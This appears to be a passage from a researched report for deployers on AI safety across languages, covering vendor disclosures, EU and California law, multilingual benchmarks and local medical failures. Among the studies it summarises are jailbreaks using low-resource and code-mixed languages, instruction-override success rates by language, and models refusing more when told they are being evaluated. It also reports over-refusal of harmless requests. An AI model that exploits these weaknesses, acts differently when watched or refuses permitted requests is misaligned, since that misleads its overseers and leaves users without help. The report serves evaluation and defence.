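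The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published a more systematic review. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but does not test the models. According to the review, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. The review found similar practices at the other companies and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

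Simula's more useful criticism for a deployer is about emphasis. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had become worse at resisting hidden instructions in documents and at handling self-harm, but gave these regressions little prominence and put them under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common across the industry.

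The card for Fable 5.1 is only partly better on this point. Anthropic says in the summary that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also says the model handled long conversations about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences, and did better with claude.ai's safety instructions. But the summary gives no figures for this, and in conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API, Mythos 5 had behaved appropriately only 54% of the time. The figures for that subject are on page 67. A manager at the non-profit who read only the summary would miss the result that should most affect the design of the message line.

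### What European law gives a business customer

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market to provide documentation to firms that intend to integrate it into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these firms a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data, but not safety results by language. A firm could still argue that unsafe answers in its customers' language are a limitation it needs to understand.

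This duty has limits. Vendors may protect trade secrets. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. A clinic that buys a finished chat service does not integrate a model itself, so it has to get its information from the firm that built the service.

A voluntary code of practice makes the duty more concrete. Signatories promise to publish a contact for requests and normally to answer customers' justified questions within 14 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain these promises. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on severe risks, and publish a summary if this is necessary to manage those risks.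 The AI Office may therefore receive test results that a deployer elsewhere, such as a ministry in Nairobi, never sees.

Whether a firm outside the EU benefits depends mostly on where its product is used. Suppose a money-transfer company in Nairobi offers an AI assistant to Kenyans living in Germany. It puts an AI system on the European market, so it has its own duties under the Act and a good claim to the documentation. The non-profit's message line serves only women in Kenya, so the Act does not cover it. A lawyer could try to argue that the non-profit is still entitled to the documentation, because Article 53 does not explicitly limit it to European firms, but the AI Office would have little reason to take up the non-profit's complaint.

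The non-profit can still benefit indirectly, because it is easier for a vendor to write one document than two. Anthropic publishes the same system card for customers everywhere, although its Irish subsidiary is the official provider of its models in the European Economic Area. The non-profit can also send the vendor the questions a European firm would ask. It has no right to an answer within 14 days, but a vendor that has already answered those questions for a European customer has little reason not to share the answers.

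### What California makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, instead requires the developer to publish the information on its website, so the non-profit can read it as easily as a firm in San Francisco can. The law covers models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic lists both this law and the European code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

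When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the languages the model supports. The report can be part of a system card. A vendor can list Kiswahili as supported because the model converses in it, even if the vendor has run no safety tests in the language.

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a weapon or a cyberattack. A model that gives bad advice about pre-eclampsia to one woman at a time falls outside this definition, even if the total harm over a year is large. Developers may redact passages to protect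 trade secrets, public safety or security. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and a deployer abroad cannot sue under it.

### How good the vendors' reasons are

Vendors have a serious security argument for withholding results. If a vendor published a table showing that a model's defences against weapons questions are weakest in a certain language, attackers would know which language to use. The test questions are sensitive too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every additional language brings in translators, translation services and annotation platforms through which dangerous details can leak, and that export controls may restrict who can see the material. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers.

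This argument is much weaker for everyday harms. Knowing that a model replies clumsily to depressed mothers in Hindi doesn't help anyone plan an attack. Even for severe risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants common rules under which developers disclose methods and overall results while keeping the sensitive questions private. A vendor could also give the weakest figures to customers in confidence.

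Cost is a better reason for not testing a language than for not reporting its results. Testing a new language requires native speakers who also know the subject, and they are hard to find for biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's main test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations, and Kiswahili would add another 16. But Anthropic has already paid to test the first 112, so reporting the headline rate separately for each of the seven languages would cost almost nothing.

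A more serious objection to splitting results by language is that many multilingual tests consist of translated English questions, and the model that scores the answers may itself be less reliable in some languages. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends checking the scoring separately for each language. Until a vendor has done this, a table by language could make a language look safe because the scoring model failed to recognise the harm. This justifies printing a warning under the table, but not preferring an average, which hides the same errors.

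No vendor can test a model in all of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full testing for the most important, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. Developers acknowledged the gap in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which call for evaluations in under-represented languages. If vendors published each language's tier, the non-profit would at least learn, before using the model with patients, whether anyone had tested it in Kiswahili.

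## Whether safety behaviour holds in other languages

How well a model's safety behaviour holds in languages other than English depends mostly on the model. Some current open-weight models give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, both in English and on average in translation. Others refuse every harmful request in English but give harmful answers to more than 10% after translation. In low-resource languages, smaller models often give irrelevant or unintelligible replies, which may do no direct harm but leave the user without help.

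### Why refusals learned in English carry over only partly

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and when they do, it covers only a few high-resource languages. This is partly because native speakers are expensive to recruit for such sensitive work, and the AI models that could translate harmful requests often refuse to (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model*).

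A model that can read Kiswahili doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests written in it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open-weight models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages such as Hindi and Arabic, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Kiswahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Refusal rates in the low-resource group ranged from 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

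The researchers examined the models' internal activity to test whether the models failed to refuse because they didn't understand the requests well enough to detect the harm. At each stage of processing, a model represents a message as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists separately over harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, v, and the product h · v is a message's harmfulness score. In the low-resource languages, harmful requests still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, so the models did detect the harm. But the scores were lower overall, and fewer harmful requests reached the range in which the models refuse.

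As an invented example, suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 5. Harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Kiswahili, while harmless ones average 2 and 0. The scores still clearly separate the two groups in Kiswahili, but most harmful requests fall below 5. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, the models refused many more harmful requests in low-resource languages, though not all. They also built a correction that needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. A vendor could use a similar correction, but a customer using the model through an API could not.

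Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less of the English signal. They translated questions that a model should decline into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each in the way people in their own communities would put it. For open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the team measured how far harmful questions shift the model's internal state along the English refusal direction:

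retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

Here r is the average difference between harmful and harmless questions in a language. A share of 100% means the other language produces the full English shift. The share was below 10% for nearly all combinations of model and language. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, but the share for Swahili in Mistral was −7%, a slight shift towards the harmless side. Localised wording made little difference for Swahili in Llama (27.7%, against 27.3% for the literal translation) and had no consistent effect elsewhere.

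The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A signal that shrinks to a tenth of its size can still be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The negative values are harder to reconcile, but the teams used different questions, examined different model layers, and compared against different references (English alone in one case, ten languages in the other). Oppong and colleagues also didn't measure the models' answers, so a retained share of 10% doesn't mean that the models refuse 90% less often.

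The earlier conclusion that refusal works much the same way in every language came from tests of 14 languages, of which only Yoruba is truly low-resource, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). Models built for local languages may have problems with refusal too. In Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major Indic languages, the internal signal for harm is almost unrelated to the one that produces a refusal, according to *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026).

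Safety behaviour can also weaken when a message mixes languages. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise their earlier experiments, mostly on open models. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 9% in English alone to about 69% when the same requests mixed two languages. Their analysis suggests that the model's attention moves away from the words that signal danger and towards harmless fragments. A similar shift could matter to the woman with the headache and the flashes of light if it led a model to give too little weight to the one phrase in her mixed-language message that points to pre-eclampsia. The 69% doesn't apply to her, because she isn't asking for anything harmful.

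Many people also type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, often with several spellings for the same word. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, but only in each language's own script. A start-up in Dhaka whose customers type romanised Bengali would have to run its own safety tests on romanised prompts.

Even good translations of English safety material leave out harms that English speakers did not think of. Banerjee and Mukherjee's group had local annotators review answers on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption across 11 cultures. Small and medium-sized models that passed standard toxicity checks still gave answers the annotators considered insensitive or harmful. The group also found that factual corrections made to a model in English often failed to take effect in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If safety fixes behave the same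 way, a vendor could correct an error the non-profit reported in English, but women who write in Kiswahili would still encounter it.

### The joint test by national institutes

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), answer in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for "Model A" and "Model B" without revealing which is which.

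The institutes started from existing English test sets and produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. The full English set had 251 attempts to override the model's instructions, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and a third AI model scored the other two models' answers. Human annotators then scored the same answers, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with the third model. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage the harm.

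On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. Acceptance rates in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate, and none fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B. A deployer's choice of model could therefore affect safety about as much as the language it works in. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm.

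The models were sometimes safer in another language than in English. On privacy, Model A scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B scored about 14 points lower. Overall, French scores were within about 1% of English scores.

Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions. For at least one of the models, annotators accepted only about half of the answers in this category in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japan's institute found that 63.7% of these attempts succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. This weakness matters to any deployer that relies on a system prompt, such as a bank that instructs its assistant never to discuss other customers' accounts. However, the test was somewhat harder than normal use because it put the instructions and the user's text in a single message.

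The models sometimes warned users but still gave part of the harmful instructions in Kiswahili, Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. When asked in Kiswahili for help with something illegal, a model listed some of the steps before pointing out that it was against the law. In another case, a model promised not to reveal a secret word and revealed it in the same reply. Sometimes an answer differed from the English one in a single piece of advice. When a user asked how to deal with a neighbour who makes unlicensed guns, the English answer was to avoid contact and tell the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many respects but recommended talking to the neighbour.

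The model judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. Annotators found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the judge had accepted 40 of those. It had also accepted 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers.

The institutes ran the test by February 2025 on two models that are now old. Most languages had a single run and few annotators (Farsi had only one annotator), who could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had scored it. Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test once they were translated or applied in another legal system. For example, a question about copying a T.S. Eliot poem is harmless in Canada, where the copyright has expired. The finding that results in other languages stay within 10 to 15% of those in English is therefore a rough indication for those two models, and a deployer shouldn't treat it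 as a safety margin for the model it uses.

### Larger differences between newer models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, several of them current, in up to 60 languages. They translated 200 harmful English requests from an existing test set and also made versions that refer to local groups, institutions or events. An AI model scored the answers. The table gives results for six of the models.

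| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Unsafe answers, localised | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

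Olmo was the least safe of the six models in languages other than English, though a buyer who looked only at English would rate it as highly as GPT-OSS and well above Gemma. Llama did worse in English than in other languages. Qwen did well on every measure, which shows that a model can be safe in many languages without refusing many harmless requests. These figures are averages, like the vendors', so they could hide a weak language: Qwen's 0.4% could mean about 24% in one language and none in the other 58.

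Local references usually made the requests a little less likely to succeed, but they also exposed failures that a test built entirely from translations would miss. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the references, about 45% of the failures that appeared in just one version appeared only in the one with local references.

The same team also showed that developers can reduce the gap with further training on multilingual examples. This training cut Apertus-8B's unsafe answers from 10.3% to 1.4%, and the benefit extended to languages not in the training data. However, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 63.3% to 51.4%. A smaller Olmo model also became much safer, but it refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%.

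Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested models that firms reach through an API. They wrote 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and had native speakers translate them. Only 1.0% of Grok-3's answers and 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's were unsafe, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B, an old, small model.

They found that the safety label was the same in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Even modest disagreement between languages can produce a figure this low. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Consistency across languages ranged from 58% to 85% depending on the model, which is still too low for a bank that wants to treat its Odia and Hindi customers alike.

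In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even wider spread among ten frontier models across ten countries. On requests written to be hard to refuse, average failure rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 99% for Mistral Large 3. Countries differed much less when averaged over all models, from 34.5% in the United States to 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. When an ordinary request contained a detail that touched on a local taboo, the models detected it 69.5% of the time for the United States but less than 40% of the time for India and Türkiye.

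### Too many refusals and incoherent answers

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on most of these tests and be useless on a maternal health line. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no unsafe answers but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. The true figure is probably lower, because when Neuwinger and colleagues asked human experts to check a sample of these requests, the experts agreed that they were harmless in only 65% of cases. In IndicSafe, Mistral-7B had the highest refusal rate, rejecting 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

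English speakers sometimes get more needless refusals than speakers of other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the same prompts in Swahili. The model seems to have reacted to particular English words. If so, it may not react to the equivalent Swahili words when it should.

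The newest models rarely refuse medical questions in any of the languages tested. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. For a non-profit that uses a recent model, wrong or confused answers may therefore be a bigger risk than refusals.

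The confusion can be severe in Somali. Many people in north-eastern Kenya speak it, so the message line would probably receive some Somali messages. For *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English. In Somali, it refused 7 and gave some harmful help with 12, and the other 81 replies were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native speaker, then tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma-2-9B gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Llama and Aya-23-8B to 2% each, and Qwen-2.5-7B to none. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests.

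The joint test found milder versions of the same problem in larger models. In Kiswahili, they sometimes repeated the question, answered a different one, or switched to English. One user asked what to do about a hacked online tax account and got an explanation of how to view transactions. In Telugu, when asked whether a man was somebody's father, a model invented a career as a film star. *TukaBench* (2026) also found that models gave more off-target or incoherent answers to harmless requests in the African languages it tested than in English, although they refused such requests about equally often.

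Incoherence can also make a model look safe, because an unintelligible reply contains no usable instructions. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries. Of the seven that gave the fewest harmful answers, four did so more because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent than because they refused. A ministry that prefers a national model should therefore ask how often the model gives useful answers as well as harmful ones.

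### Why some studies find a small gap and others a large one

Four of these studies include Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and their results for it are hard to reconcile at first sight.

| Study | Languages | What the researchers counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aziz and colleagues | Six low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused | 32.5% (83.5% in high-resource languages) |
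| Dahir | Somali | Harmful requests refused | 7% (100% in English) |
| Dahir | Somali | Harmful requests answered with real help | 12% (0% in English) |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Up to 60 languages | Unsafe answers | 15.9% |
| Gaikwad | Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog | Unsafe answers | 9.3% (0% in English) |

The last row comes from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), which ran 75 harmful prompts per language on a laptop. The gap looks very large when researchers count missing refusals and much smaller when they count harmful answers, because many replies in low-resource languages are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Which measure matters more depends on the product. A bank worried about customers seeking help with fraud should look at harmful answers. The message line should look at both, because a gibberish reply to a woman's question about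 bleeding is also unsafe.

Gaikwad sees signs of progress, and contrasts the 9.3% with a widely cited result from 2023, when researchers used low-resource languages to get GPT-4 to give harmful answers 79% of the time. The two figures come from different models and tests, so they don't establish a trend on their own. The low rates for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS in 60 languages are better evidence that developers can now make the gap very small. Olmo's results show that some recent models still have a gap.

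A clumsy translation may make a model seem less safe by hiding the harm in a request, or safer by garbling the request so badly that no dangerous answer is possible. Models also handle long, complicated requests less well in other languages than in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse such requests, its answers scored 51 out of 100 for harmfulness in other languages and 73 in English. Part of the gap arose because many scripts need more tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the same content, so the limit on answer length cut off more of the answers. Some of the apparent safety outside English may therefore disappear as models become more fluent. In Dahir's test, Gemma had the best Somali and wrote all nine of the harmful answers that were in coherent Somali throughout.

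Test conditions can also make models look safer than they are in use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four open models in six languages and, in some runs, told them they were being evaluated. Telling them this multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by 2.35 to 3.45. A model that normally refuses half of such requests would then refuse 70 to 78%.

Conversation length may matter most for the message line, but there is little evidence on it. Gaikwad cites a study that found up to 195% more failures in non-English conversations of several turns than in single English messages. That comparison changes both language and length, so it can't show how much each contributed. Neuwinger and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri all used single messages. Anthropic tested long conversations but didn't name the languages. The non-profit therefore has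 no published figure for how the model handles a distressed woman who exchanges messages with it in Kiswahili and English for half an hour.

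## Failures caused by local facts, services and customs

In Malawi, a pregnant woman may report that her waters have broken in words that literally mean "I have thrown away water". An AI system could misinterpret this as a household chore and fail to send her to a clinic. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, gave this example at the India AI Impact Summit on February 20, 2026, and her remarks seem to be its first published source. She was describing what would happen if a developer had not prepared a model for the phrase, and she named no product or patient, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). But the summary above the transcript lists it as an example of AI models failing.

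It is still a good example because the vendors' tests of harmful requests would not catch the mistake. The woman isn't asking for anything harmful, so the model has nothing to refuse, and a polite reply about drinking enough water would count as harmless. Wrong answers like this have at least four causes, which the table illustrates with invented cases from the Kenyan message line.

| Cause | What could happen on the message line |
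| --- | --- |
| Mistranslated words | A woman uses an idiom for the start of labour, and the model misses it |
| Facts or guidelines from another country | The model recommends a treatment that Kenyan guidelines advise against |
| Services that don't exist locally | The model tells her to call an ambulance, but none serves her village |
| Harms missing from the vendor's list | A stranger demands a "clinic fee" by mobile money, and the model explains how to send it |

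### Words that lose their meaning

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The panel presents these as real translations but doesn't report that any patient received one.

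Tests suggest that the danger depends heavily on the language and the model. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested AI models on translating medical conversations, among other texts. In Dinka and Kanuri, the models often invented the entire conversation. Some inventions had nothing to do with the original. Those that stayed on the subject are probably worse, because a nurse relying on the translation has no reason to doubt them.

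*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa. Among models small enough for a clinic to run itself, evaluators judged 5% of the English answers harmful and 38% of the Hausa ones. Extra medical training did not help, and some models replied in an unrelated African language. The one frontier model in the test gave no harmful answers in either language, though its score for clinical correctness fell slightly in Hausa, from 2.00 to 1.75. A clinic that chooses a small model because its internet connection is poor may take on a risk that a clinic using a frontier model through an API largely avoids.

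Speech adds another chance for error. An opinion piece in The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, recounts how an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical consultations, failed in use. The writer believes a system trained on African accents and mixed-language speech would have coped with the same patients. This is one person's account and gives no error rate. A product that supports "Kiswahili" may also handle less local speech than a buyer expects. At the summit, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub pointed out that people in Nairobi speak Sheng, an urban slang, and that the Kiswahili of Mombasa is different again.

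Models can also misread the shorthand clinics use. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice. In one case, the clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision".

### Facts and guidelines from elsewhere

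The same review found that GPT-4o wrongly flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who believed the model might have treated a healthy patient.

Such errors were rare. The reviewing physicians judged that 99% of the model's responses fitted local guidelines and that only seven did not suit the patient's circumstances or culture. They considered 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, mostly because the model suggested an unsuitable drug or missed an important diagnosis, which can happen in any country. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reports a similarly low rate, with experts judging 42 of 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

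*AfriMed-QA* (2024) tested 30 models on questions from over 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The models did clearly worse on the multiple-choice questions than on the US licensing exam. But *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found that five newer models outscored Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5, and the doctors averaged 2.86. The family physicians who scored the answers did not know who had written each one.

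The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage in some ways, since they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop and more than half had less than a year's experience. But the researchers had removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors before they drew the sample. In Rwanda, the best models did about as well on questions from community health workers, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

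These results suggest that foreign facts are becoming less of a problem for strong models, at least in English. However, Mwaniki and colleagues instructed each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. A non-profit whose system prompt doesn't mention Kenya can't assume it would get answers of the same quality.

### The Kenyan critique of HealthBench

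HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, scores answers against criteria written by doctors. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that these criteria rest on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence. Doctors' opinions include regional habits and personal preferences, and a model trained to score well would learn those too. The mostly Kenyan team also says that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases thinly and does not fit guidelines in poorer countries well, and warns that automated grading may add its own biases.

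The team proposes a test with these features:

- Every scoring criterion links to a clinical guideline, with a version number so that the test can change when the guideline does.
- Criteria with better evidence behind them count for more. The team would use GRADE, a standard system for rating how certain medical evidence is.
- Local conditions can override a general rule. For example, a criterion might normally give points for ordering a scan, but in a clinic without a scanner it could give them for referring the patient.
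- What later happens to patients feeds back into the scoring.

The critique is only a proposal. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the team worked from HealthBench's published documentation and from Kenyan, South African and WHO guidelines, and ran no models. The critique therefore can't show how much a model's score would change under the new rules.

*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) partly answers the objection about evidence. It checked 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional, a newer test, and found that authoritative guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. But a criterion can match one respected guideline and still conflict with Kenya's. *ClinConsensus* (2026), by Chinese researchers, makes a similar complaint about the original test, which it describes as written in English and lacking coverage of guidelines specific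 to China.

Choosing the right guideline is difficult even within one country. *Beyond the Benchmark*, a blog post by Qhala, the Nairobi organisation where most of the critique's authors work, cites a study that found over 90 guidelines in use in Kenyan primary care. Qhala writes that an imported model faces no equivalent of the national exam that doctors have to pass before they can practise in a new country.

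Twelve days before their critique, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) published a method for building such a benchmark in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*. They divided Kenya's national guidelines into searchable passages, which a Google model used to draft thousands of questions in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians then refined the questions. The benchmark tests whether a model can spot a rare condition, make the right decision at each step of a case, and adapt to the setting. Early results showed significant gaps in performance. The high scores from Mwaniki and colleagues may differ because their physicians rated free-form advice, which may be more forgiving than questions tied to a specific passage.

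### Advice that assumes missing services

Medical advice can follow a clinical guideline and still be useless if the recommended drug isn't available locally. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in Kenya in which clinicians said an AI tool they were using had suggested drugs that were unavailable or not part of the local protocol, which made them trust it less. The clinicians knew which drugs they could get, but a woman who receives the same suggestion by text may spend a day's wages on transport before she learns that the drug is unavailable.

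Local services can also make a deployment succeed. According to the United Nations panel, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Without that network, the software would still have detected the disease but saved far fewer people's sight.

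In finance, the paper records that a system relies on are often missing. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gives the example of credit-scoring systems that shut out informal workers. A market trader may repay every loan on time but have no payslip for the system to read. Orembo names no lender, so this is an illustration rather than a documented failure of an imported model. Orembo also points out that safety rules assume working institutions. For example, a right to appeal against an automated welfare decision does little good if no office hears appeals.

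### Harms missing from the vendor's list

The UN panel warns that safeguards against misuse may not fit local patterns, and suggests that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language. A hypothetical text might read, "I sent you 2,000 shillings by mistake, please return it." It contains no threat, link or bank name, so a fraud filter built around fake bank emails might let a model write thousands of variations. The panel does not report that this has happened.

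Chair gave the example of a farming tool that gives women spoken advice on planting in a male-sounding voice. In a community with a lot of gender-based violence, Chair said, this could make an existing problem worse even if the advice was correct. Chair added that something similar had happened with internet services for a community, but the transcript doesn't show that it has happened with an AI farming tool. A vendor that tests only text would miss the problem.

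Election harms are better documented, although not as failures of localisation. The UN panel cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had planned them for 2024. These fakes circulated in real life, but the count doesn't show whether a vendor's safeguard failed because it didn't recognise a local politician. Such a failure is plausible, since a filter that blocks imitations of presidents may not cover candidates for a county assembly.

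### Why the same error can do more damage

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) explains differences in harm by splitting risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets the hazard do harm, and exposure is the surface where the two meet.

They illustrate this with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used largely the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The disease was the same, but health services there were weak and still had to treat existing patients while the money went to eradication. Large areas had malaria and few clinics.

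The same reasoning applies to a model's mistakes. Suppose two message lines each receive messages from 1,000 women with signs of pre-eclampsia in a year, and the model wrongly reassures 2% of them, or 20 women on each line. In a city where midwives see their patients every week, 19 of the 20 might still get help in time, but perhaps only 8 would in a district where antenatal visits are rare. That would leave one woman in danger in the city and 12 in the district, although a vendor's test would show the same 2% error rate for both.

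These numbers are invented, but backup is limited in much of Africa. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 the WHO considers necessary for universal health coverage. Exposure is also growing. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

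Limited services are also the best argument for using an imperfect tool. In the Kenyan clinics, Agweyu and colleagues found safety problems in 37% of the notes clinicians had written before they consulted GPT-4o. The model's advice fully removed the risk in 118 cases, while its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. These counts don't account for how serious each case was, but they suggest that rejecting the tool because of its errors could have left more patients at risk.

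Ireri and colleagues built their framework for disasters. They call a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. They prefer a percentage to a fixed sum because a loss of $200 billion would equal about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. São Tomé and Príncipe would reach 5% with a loss of about $40 million, far below the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

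The harm must also be sudden and must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues would class 1,000 deaths over a decade as a societal impact, which calls for other methods. A message line that fails a few women every month would not count, just as it would not under California's law.

### Whose harms the safety agenda covers

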